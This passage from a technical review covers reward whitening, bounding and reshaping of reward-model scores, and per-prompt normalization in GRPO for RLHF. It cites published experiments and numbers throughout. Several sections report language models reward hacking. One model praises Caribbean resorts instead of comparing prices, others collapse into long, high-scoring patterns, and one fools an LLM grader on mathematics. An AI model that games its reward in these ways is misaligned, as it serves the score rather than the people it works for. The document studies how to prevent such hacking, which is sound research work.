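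In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by contrast, an episode ends when the model produces the end-of-text token, so lengths vary. Whitening then creates an incentive to write longer or shorter responses, provided that the padding after a response receives no reward. If the padding rewards were also whitened and counted, whitening would again add the same constant the same number of times to every response, which would remove this incentive.

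### Whitening and the length of summaries

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening as an optional part of their system. They trained 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models to summarize Reddit posts, with 512 summaries in each minibatch. GPT-3.5 rated their best 6.9B model's summaries better than the human-written references almost 80% of the time.

Models trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries, which won less often in comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. At equal summary lengths, models trained with and without whitening performed about the same.

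The shorter summaries fit the derivation. The average score was probably positive by the end of training, since the PPO summaries in the paper's examples mostly score between about 1 and 5. With summaries of up to 53 tokens, s would usually be below 1 at such scores, so the constant would act as a penalty. In the table above, the penalty for ten extra tokens is 0.38 at a score of 4. A policy would then add those tokens only if the reward model's scores implied at least a 59% chance that the longer summary was better.

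Whitening could also have shortened the summaries by making training less effective. The models wrote longer summaries after PPO than before it, so a policy that had learned less would write shorter ones and win less often. Whitening interferes with the critic in this system. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are on the scale of the original scores, not the whitened rewards. The code also limits changes in the critic's predictions to 0.2 per update, which is more restrictive when the targets are more spread out.

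The comparison at equal lengths is evidence against this explanation. PPO models beat the models they started from at every summary length, so a less effective version of PPO should have done worse at equal length too. A length penalty is therefore the better explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it. A direct test would compare the whitening code with a version that divides by s and adds no constant.

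The lower win rate also does not show that the whitened models wrote worse summaries. The PPO models' win rate under GPT-3.5 rose with summary length, which may reflect a bias in the judge or mean that longer summaries are better. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A per-token penalty would work against that bias. But if the aim is shorter summaries, an explicit length penalty is easier to control than one whose size and sign depend on the average score.

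Reward whitening has since become an option that users must switch on. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, an older version of the documentation for its TRL library, describes a PPO implementation that largely follows the structure of Ziegler and colleagues. The current version, *PPO Trainer*, describes one based on the work of Huang and colleagues, with whitening off by default, as it is in Swift, another training library. Hugging Face's benchmark also leaves whitening off. In that benchmark, PPO raised the win rate of a 1B model's summaries, as judged by GPT-4o mini, from 33.0% to 64.7%. TRL now keeps this PPO trainer in its experimental module.

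## Bounding and reshaping reward model scores against reward hacking, 2023 to 2026

DQN clipped Atari rewards to make optimization easier, although the goal was still a high game score. A reward model's score, by contrast, is only an estimate of what people want, and it is often least reliable where it is highest. Bounding the score can therefore bring training closer to the designers' aim, as well as make it steadier.

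*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained using PPO without a bound on the reward. When a user asked the model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never compared the prices.

Training finds such errors because it searches for high scores. Under a KL penalty with beta set to 1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its score and then normalizes, so overrating a response by 3 points makes it about 20 times as likely as it should be relative to other responses. A response that deserves −7 but scores −4 stays rare, while one that deserves 3 but scores 6 can crowd out better responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise traces over-optimization mainly to errors among high-scoring responses.

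Fu and colleagues measured where reward model scores stop being reliable. The gap between two responses' scores implies a probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. During training, they compared this probability with how often DeepSeek-V3, a language model acting as judge, preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The two matched at first, but matched less well once the implied probability passed about 0.8, a lead of only 1.4 points.

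### Clipping normalized scores

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of ways to restrain reward scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 28,000 prompts, in experiments conducted mostly in Chinese. With ordinary PPO, the losses looked stable and the scores rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The model had settled into a few patterns that earned high scores. Its KL divergence from the starting model rose, its responses grew longer, and its next-word probabilities became more concentrated. The distribution of scores kept its shape while training was healthy, but then developed a long tail.

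Their remedy was to normalize each score r and then clip it:

clip( (r − m)/s, −δ, δ ),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and δ is the bound. In their final recipe, PPO-max, m and s come from a running record of past scores, and the program subtracts the KL penalty after clipping.

Reward scaling alone made no visible difference, but clipping made training more stable. With the clipping bound δ at 0.3, the run stayed stable throughout training, but the KL divergence and other warning signs kept rising, and the researchers expected that a longer run would also collapse. Runs with larger bounds looked similar early on but later moved further from the starting model and reached higher scores, which did not mean that people liked the responses more. Early in training, response length changed similarly under every method tested, which the researchers thought might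 reflect a bias in the reward model.

A bound of 0.3 is severe because, if scores follow a bell curve, it clips the roughly 76% that lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean. For those responses, the clipped score shows only whether the raw score was above or below average. The raw score at which clipping begins also rises during training, because m rises as the model earns higher scores. If m goes from 0 to 4 while s stays at 1, that point moves from 0.3 to 4.3.

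Zheng and colleagues also tried normalizing and clipping the advantages. A strict bound on the advantages had a similar effect to one on the reward, but a good bound was harder to find. Since the two approaches should do much the same thing in theory, they recommended adjusting the reward. Clipping the reward score also limits the critic's targets, while clipping the advantages does not. They warned against combining many such changes, because advantage clipping sometimes conflicted with limits on the critic's updates.

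They suggested a fairly loose bound on the score, together with other restraints on the policy. Of the methods they tested, only a KL divergence penalty or an entropy term gave lasting stability, and the entropy term failed when they changed one of its settings by 10%. Score clipping thus seems to have delayed the collapse more than prevented it.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Clipping counts a reward model score in full up to a bound and ignores any increase beyond it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) started from a definition of the alignment goal and derived a transformation that limits high scores gradually.

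They call a response good if a person would prefer it to some chosen reference response. The trained model should then write what the starting model would write if one kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y should be proportional to

q(y) × P(y is good),

where q is the starting model's probability. With beta at 1, the exponential formula gives a policy proportional to q(y) × exp(u(y)), where u is whatever reward the program uses. The two agree if u is the logarithm of P(y is good). A reward model trained on pairs estimates that probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. The reward should therefore be

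u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The transformed reward rises almost one for one with the raw score when a response is much worse than the reference, and levels off once the response is clearly better. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Compared with the starting model, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. If the chances are instead 1% and 10%, the factor is 11 with raw scores and 10 with the transform, so training still favors improvements to poor responses nearly as strongly.

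The transform also changes the result of adding scores for two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while response B has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total because B's high score on one property offsets its low score on the other, but the transformed scores favor A by a factor of 1.8.

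Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small version of PaLM 2 and a 220-million-parameter reward model. For helpfulness, they set r_ref for each prompt at about the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. For harmlessness, they based it on variants of "I can't answer that". They trained models with many KL weights and compared models at similar distances from the starting model. The transform gave better results at every distance, as judged by both a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one and may share some of its errors, so the PaLM 2 evaluation is more independent.

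At similar KL divergences, the transformed runs produced fewer very low and very high scores. They also relied less on two shortcuts that training on raw scores had reinforced, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it shifts all scores for a given prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref made results worse. A reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, so a fixed reference of 0 may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

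### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues argued that a good reward for RLHF has an upper and lower bound, and that it rises quickly at first and then levels off. Large rewards make the critic's job harder, which in turn makes the advantages erratic. Leveling off limits the gain from high scores, where hacking is more likely. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

reward = average over m of σ(r − r_m),

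where r_1, r_2 and so on are the scores of responses that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the chance that the new response beats one from the starting model. When training begins, r is typically close to the reference scores, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Here is how a hard cap at 5 and the two smooth functions treat four scores, with a single reference score of 0:

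| Score | Capped at 5 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| 9 | 5 | −0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Under the cap, raising a score from 2 to 5 still adds 3 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 9 adds nothing. Under the sigmoid, the reward rises by 0.38 as the score goes from 0 to 2, by 0.11 from 2 to 5, and by less than 0.01 from 5 to 9. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid differ mostly on bad responses. Scores of −5 and −9 stay about 4 points apart under the log-sigmoid, but the sigmoid puts both within 0.01 of zero.

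The main comparison used Gemma2-2B models trained with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. After each model had trained for one pass over the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared its responses to the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions with those of the starting model, with a correction for length. DeepSeek-V3 also graded each model on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

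| Method | Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | r | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Mean and spread | (r − m)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | r cut to m ± s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | (r − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | average of σ(r − r_m) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

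The mean, spread, minimum and maximum are running statistics. Three more methods changed the reward model instead of its scores. One of them, averaging the weights of five reward models, had a win rate of 60.7%, and the other two had win rates of 0%.

A win rate near zero means that the model had collapsed by the end of the run. The table therefore shows which methods avoided collapse over a full pass through the data, not how good each model was at its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is a longer period in which both the score and the win rate are high, so the exact stopping point matters less. In a second pass over the data, PAR maintained its win rate, while the win rates of min-max and weight averaging declined.

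The clip's limits move with the running mean and spread of the rewards, so its failure doesn't show that fixed bounds would fail. In a separate test with a fixed ceiling, as in min(r, 5), lowering the ceiling reduced hacking.

### Does it matter that the ranking stays the same?

Mean-and-spread normalization and PAR's sigmoid both preserve the ranking of responses, so preserving the ranking does not explain why the normalization fails. Under both, the response that best exploits the reward model still ranks first. With no KL penalty and unlimited training, a policy free to choose any response would end up with the same top-scoring one under PAR as under raw scores. Only a hard cap removes the preference for that response, because it gives every response above the cap the same score.

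Min-max rescaling is also linear at any given moment, yet it did almost as well as PAR, probably because it strengthened the KL penalty. These runs used a beta of 0.005, so if the scores span 20 points, dividing them by 20 has the same effect on the best policy as raising beta to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 with unshaped scores also lowered the score and improved the win rate.

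The sigmoid can be seen as a KL penalty that grows with the score. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference score, which gives an effective beta of 0.02 for small gains there. The effective beta rises to about 0.05 at 2 points above the reference and about 0.75 at 5 points. Linear rescaling applies the same effective beta at every score, so a value high enough to stop hacking also holds back improvements to poor responses.

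All the methods in the table used the same beta, although they shrink the scores by different amounts, so it is hard to say how much of PAR's lead over plain PPO comes from the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues' comparison at matched KL divergences is better evidence that shape matters. Fu and colleagues compared several curves, and those that subtracted reference scores beat the others. With a curve that started nearly flat and then rose abruptly, the policy learned slowly and later hacked the reward. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

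### Stabilizing the critic

Part of PAR's benefit seems to come from helping the optimizer, as older reward scaling methods did. Fu and colleagues trained four models on a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. When Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B were trained on raw scores with PPO, they first showed reward hacking, with rising scores and falling win rates. Then their scores collapsed too. A falling score is not reward hacking, because the policy is failing to increase even the reward it is trained on. PAR prevented both failures. On Qwen3-4B, training did not collapse with either method, and PAR made little difference.

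Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a steadier critic. They support this with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − gamma)² if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1. With their gamma of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. If we ignore the KL penalty, each response gets one reward between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25.

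PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate ended near 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without it, and both had been falling. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 to 0.81, but with 256 test prompts the difference could be noise. These results fit the critic explanation, but GRPO's normalization also undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 5, 6, 7 and 9 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes them into a range of 0.007, but GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, 0.0025. The best response's advantage is still 0.96, compared with 1.52 for raw scores.

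The human evaluation is limited. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from one PAR run and preferred the trained model's response about 70% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They did not evaluate plain PPO this way. DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs instead of reward model scores, also did well on this dataset and beat both GRPO versions on Llama3.1-8B, with a win rate of about 0.74.

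### What a bound discards

A bound limits high scores whether they are inflated or earned. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a hard cap reduced hacking but gave excellent and acceptable responses the same reward, and sometimes performed worse than raw scores. A sigmoid preserves only a little of the difference. When the reward model correctly scores one response 5 and another 9, PAR's sigmoid gives the better one less than 0.01 more reward.

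How much useful information a bound discards depends on the reward model. *Chasing the Tail* also argues that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide training well. It uses a language model to compare pairs of responses and turn the differences into new grading criteria. A reward model improved in this way has more useful information at the top of its range, so a tight bound would discard more. But a sigmoid may not be tight enough for a poor reward model, because it still has 64% of its maximum slope at a probability of 0.8, where Fu and colleagues saw reliability weaken.

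Reward models that grade each step of a solution need a different kind of bound, because the model being trained can collect more reward by adding steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two methods meant to prevent this, one that caps each step's reward and one that limits the change in reward between neighboring steps. A cap alone removes the incentive to add useless steps only if an extra step cannot earn a positive reward. With a cap of 0.5, for example, ten useless steps could still earn a total of 5.

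Other methods leave the scores unchanged. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes favoring policies for which small parameter changes have little effect, because the reward model tends to be more accurate for such policies. In its experiments, this raised win rates judged by GPT and stopped a model from fooling the language model that graded its mathematics.

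### Advantages with uncertain signs

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) focus on the advantages instead. If a reward model error flips an advantage's sign, training reinforces a response it should have discouraged, or discourages one it should have reinforced. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how small an error would be enough to flip the sign.

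A typical reward model computes a list of numbers, or features, describing the response, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. The advantage A is the response's score minus the mean score of its group. If the last layer's weights change by a total distance of at most ε, A can change by at most ε × d, where d is the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

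radius = |A| / d.

The program multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, which gives the worst value it could have after a change of size ε. With ε at 0.2:

| Advantage | d | Radius | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.2 |
| 3.0 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −1.0 |

The method reverses the second advantage because it is close to zero. It reverses the third, despite its size, because the response is so unusual that its reward model score is fragile. In each batch, the method sets ε so that a chosen fraction of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has a radius below ε.

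Ono and colleagues trained small models to summarize posts and follow instructions, using a stronger model in place of human judgment. Their baseline was a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, SignCert-PO had a 60.0% win rate against human-written references, compared with 21.0% for the baseline. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings. In the sixth, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 66.0% with SignCert-PO, 66.9% with the baseline and 78.3% with a method that keeps the policy close to familiar behavior.

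As with PAR, much of the largest gain came from avoiding a late collapse. The Pythia baseline reached 55.8% at its best point during training, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO did not remove the need for a KL penalty either, since both versions collapsed when beta was only 0.001. It helped most when the reward model had little training data.

In practice, d varied little between responses, so the multiplier depended mostly on the size of the advantage. A simpler version that ignored d still reached 54.3%. Most of the improvement over the baseline came from shrinking or reversing small advantages, which can occur at any score. A bound on scores addresses a different error, in which the reward model greatly overrates one response.

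Ono and colleagues note that such an error can also flip the signs of other advantages in the group. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the last gets a 9. The mean rises from 1.5 to 3, and the third response's advantage falls from 0.5 to −1. With scores capped at 4, the mean would be 1.75 and that advantage would still be positive, at 0.25. Their experiments did not test a bounded score, either as an alternative to SignCert-PO or combined with it.

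## Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation in GRPO, 2024 to 2026

The GRPO baseline in Ono and colleagues' experiments leaves out a step of standard GRPO, the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a model for mathematics, and later used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio clipping but needs no critic. For each prompt, the program samples a group of responses and gives each response the advantage

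A = (r − m) / (s + ε),

where r is the response's reward, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant. Every token of the response gets the same advantage.

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response in a group of eight is right, the mean m is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is 0.33. The right response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

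PPO's minibatch normalization divides every advantage in the minibatch by the same number. GRPO divides by 0.33 for one prompt and 0.5 for another, so it also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G responses are right, the prompt contributes

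( √(k(G − k)) / G ) × ( average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones ),

where each gradient is that of a response's log-probability. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor is the square of that.

| Right responses out of 8 | Factor with division | Factor without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
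| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The factor is largest for evenly split groups, with or without the division. A group with one right response has 66% of an evenly split group's factor with the division and 44% without it. The division therefore shifts influence toward prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The size of an update also depends on the difference between the two average gradients, which varies from prompt to prompt.

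### The arcsine target

This shift in influence amounts to a different optimization target. Let p be the model's probability of answering a given prompt correctly. Without the division, the expected update is the gradient of p, up to a constant factor, because subtracting the mean does not change its direction. In a large group of right-or-wrong rewards, s is close to √(p(1 − p)), so with the division the expected update is

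∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

To find the function that has this gradient, differentiate 2 arcsin √p. The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²) and the derivative of √p is 1/(2√p), which gives

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. This follows from the chain rule, because the gradient of 2 arcsin √p with respect to the model's parameters is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the GRPO update. Without the division by the standard deviation, the same method increases the average of p.

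GRPO weights a small gain in a prompt's success rate p by the derivative 1/√(p(1 − p)). Without the division by the standard deviation, this weight is the same for every prompt.

| Success rate | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10 | 2.6 |

The last column follows from Bay and Yearick's exact formula for groups of limited size. They also give an approximation, in which a group of size G achieves a fraction

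1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

of the large-group weight. It works well for prompts of medium difficulty but poorly at the extremes. For eight responses and a success rate of 5%, it gives 0.67, while the exact fraction is 0.54. Reaching 95% of the large-group weight takes 11 responses when the success rate is 50%, and 69 when it is 5%.

At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response and contribute nothing. When one correct response appears, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 9.9 under the large-group formula. Gains on a 1% prompt therefore count about 1.4 times as much as gains on a 50% prompt in groups of eight, rather than five times as much as in the large-group limit. Derivations based on that limit overstate the reweighting in ordinary training runs.

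Other ways of weighting responses lead to other targets. If the program averages the gradients of the right responses and ignores the wrong ones, the target is close to log p, with a weight of 1/p that favors hard prompts but not easy ones. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a target close to the log odds of success. According to Bay and Yearick, statisticians have long used the arcsine function because it makes the noise in a measured proportion about the same size at every p. That is useful for analyzing data, but it does not explain why a designer should want a model to maximize the function. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate.

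### When the change of target matters

Both the success rate and its arcsine version are highest when p is 1. A model that can learn to answer every prompt correctly therefore has the same best policy under either target. With only one prompt, the two targets rank all policies identically. Davis and Recht compared choosing between the targets to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, which often lead to similar classifiers.

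The targets can move in opposite directions when prompts compete for the same parameters. Suppose a change to the model raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 11%, but lowers it on another from 50% to 39%. The average success rate falls by half a point. The large-group GRPO target gains 0.48 from the hard prompt and loses 0.22 from the other, so it rises. With groups of eight, the target also rises, but by less. The weights also matter if training stops early, because they affect which prompts improve first.

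A KL penalty can make the two targets lead to different final policies even for one prompt, because GRPO's division rescales the reward but not the penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an idealized version without ratio clipping, in which each round finds the exact best policy given the advantages from the previous round. A right response's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1/s, so the odds of success after each round are

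new odds = reference odds × exp( 1 / (beta × √(p(1 − p))) ),

where p is the success rate from the previous round and the reference odds are those of the model before training. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root so that the exponent stays finite.) Without the division, the exponent is simply 1/beta. Each prompt thus has an effective beta equal to beta times its standard deviation.

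A beta of 1 is larger than usual but makes the effect easy to see. If the reference model solves a prompt 10% of the time, the success rate settles at about 45% with the division and 23% without it. If it starts at 50%, it rises to nearly 100% with the division and 73% without it. As success becomes more common, the standard deviation shrinks, which weakens the penalty and raises the success rate further. With a beta of 0.1, the difference almost disappears, because a prompt that starts at 10% would end above 99.9% even without the division.

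Mroueh proved that if this process settles, it settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's. The success rate would also rise without the division, because the odds would be multiplied by exp(1/beta). The process does not always settle. With a beta of 5 and a reference success rate of 0.1%, the success rate jumps to about 35% after one round and falls back to about 0.15% after the next.

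On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GRPO raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average success rate from 21% to 37.5%. With beta at 0.1, the success rate on nearly every problem the reference model sometimes solved should have ended close to 100% according to the formula. Mroueh attributed the gap to statistical and computational error. Success rates on some problems oscillated as predicted, and those on problems the reference model never solved hardly changed.

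### Difficulty bias

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. They called this a question-level difficulty bias, as Bay and Yearick recount, and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also drops a separate adjustment for response length, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the division.

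Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the bias in practice using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They looked at how much of the total update would come from problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Assuming very large groups, the division raised that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from problems solved between 40% and 60% of the time fell from 22.8% to 17.5%.

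The shift was much smaller in simulated training with groups of eight, where the extreme problems accounted for 14.3% of the update without the division and 17.0% with it. A bigger limitation of small groups is that many produce no update. On Big-Math, the responses would be all correct or all incorrect in 44% of groups of eight and still in 17% of groups of 64, and 11.2% of the problems were always or never solved in the recorded attempts. The division cannot help in such groups because their advantages are already 0. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

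The same simulation shows a possible benefit of the extra weight. Over 150 steps on 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the average success rate of the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. Replacing the uniform groups, as in DAPO, was faster still but took 3.5 times as many samples. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt could not make another worse. At the same learning rate, the division also at least doubles the update from every mixed group, so some of the faster progress may come from larger steps overall.

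In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison on a real language model, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two grid games and two kinds of math problem. The table gives the model's highest success rate on each task.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 70.9% | 23.2% |
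| MetaMathQA (math questions) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Countdown (reaching a number by arithmetic) | 95.7% | 96.5% |

GRPO's average was almost 12 points higher, but all of its lead came from FrozenLake. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a point of each other. FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so successes may be rare early in training, when the extra weight on lopsided groups would be most useful. The length adjustment could also have contributed to the lead.

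### A defense based on curvature

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defended the division as a way to give each prompt a suitable step size. In gradient ascent, a long step can overshoot where curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move. A standard rule therefore makes the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

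They proved that the curvature of a prompt's success rate, p, is at most a constant times the variance of its rewards, p(1 − p). This suggests dividing by the variance, but the bound holds only at the current parameters, and the curvature may increase during the step. They also bounded the curvature by a constant times the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), across a region large enough to contain the whole step. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore allows a larger step size for prompts with success rates near 0 or 1, where this bound is low.

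The resulting theorem gives GRPO a better convergence guarantee than the same method without the division if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A prompt's standard deviation is 0.4 when its success rate is 20% or 80%, and can be at most 0.5. In one training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to about 0.19, well below the threshold. But a better guarantee does not prove that training is faster, because the actual speed can differ from the bound.

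The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct response, that gradients are exact, and that the model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. It further assumes that gradients for different prompts are orthogonal, so that improving on one prompt neither helps nor hurts another. Ge and colleagues found that gradients were nearly orthogonal early in training but became increasingly related later. Across prompts at the same point in training, their estimate of curvature did rise with reward variance, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

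They then proposed IS-GRPO, a variant whose guarantee does not require orthogonal gradients. It still divides by each prompt's standard deviation and also selects prompts with probability proportional to that standard deviation. The two factors cancel in the expected update, leaving a multiple of the gradient of the average success rate. IS-GRPO thus keeps the adjusted step sizes without optimizing the arcsine target. However, the program must maintain an estimate of every prompt's standard deviation.

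The experiments used groups of eight responses to compare ordinary GRPO, a version that divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and a version with no division. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K performed about the same with each method for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training accuracy with GRPO was higher than with no division, by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and about 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close.

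This is good evidence that the division can help optimization, because the undivided version ended with a lower average success rate even though it optimizes that rate directly. The larger gain on hard problems is weaker evidence about the cause, since extra weight on hard prompts could produce it without any benefit from adapting to curvature.

When Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, GRPO did best of the three methods on a separate test set, but they ran each method only once. When the model could already solve most of its training problems, three runs per method showed no distinguishable difference between the methods. Few prompts then produced mixed groups, and those that did had similar standard deviations, so dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation changed little. IS-GRPO kept a small lead, probably because it stops selecting prompts that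 the model always solves.

### Small differences between graded rewards

Right-or-wrong rewards limit how much the division can magnify an advantage. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong response, s is at least 0.33, so advantages grow by at most a factor of about three. With graded rewards, such as reward model scores or partial credit, the only limit comes from the small ε added to s.

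Suppose two responses to one prompt score 0.51 and 0.50. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on which response scored higher. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise in larger groups. If eight responses are equally good and a reward model's errors spread their scores by 0.01, the advantages are still about 1 in size.

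With a KL penalty, a standard deviation of 0.005 also cuts the effective beta to 0.005 times the chosen value, so the model may move far from the reference over a meaningless difference in reward. The arcsine target does not apply to graded rewards, because their mean does not determine their standard deviation, so two prompts with the same average score can have very different weights.

*RAGEN-2* provides evidence that prompts whose rewards barely vary are poor training material. Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts in each Sokoban batch by reward variance and trained four separate models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. Sokoban's rewards are graded, with points for each box on a target, a bonus for finishing and a small penalty per move.

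| Prompts used for training | Range of reward variance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% |

Without the division, a prompt whose rewards vary little can have only a small effect through those rewards. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of its expected reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by that standard deviation removes this limit, so reward differences caused by chance can have as much influence as real ones. The experiment with four models did not compare training with and without the division, so it does not measure this effect directly. Low-variance prompts may also do worse because they contain little to learn from, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus keep changing the model.

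The measured gradients do not settle the question either. The part of the gradient due to rewards grew with reward variance, while the part due to the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. For prompts with almost no reward variance, the paper's text describes the reward gradients as nearly vanishing, but a figure caption describes them as substantial and almost free of useful signal. Gradients like those in the caption are what one would expect if the division amplified noise.

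Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy that ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps only the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. With GRPO, this raised the success rate by 9.0 points on Sokoban, 1.2 on MetaMathQA and 2.2 on Countdown, but lowered it by 3.0 on FrozenLake. The average gain is 2.4 points, although the paper's table lists 3.7. Dr. GRPO gained only 0.8 points, as expected if the filter mainly removed noise that the division had amplified. But PPO, which has no separate divisor for each prompt, gained 6.9 points, so the filter must also help in other ways.

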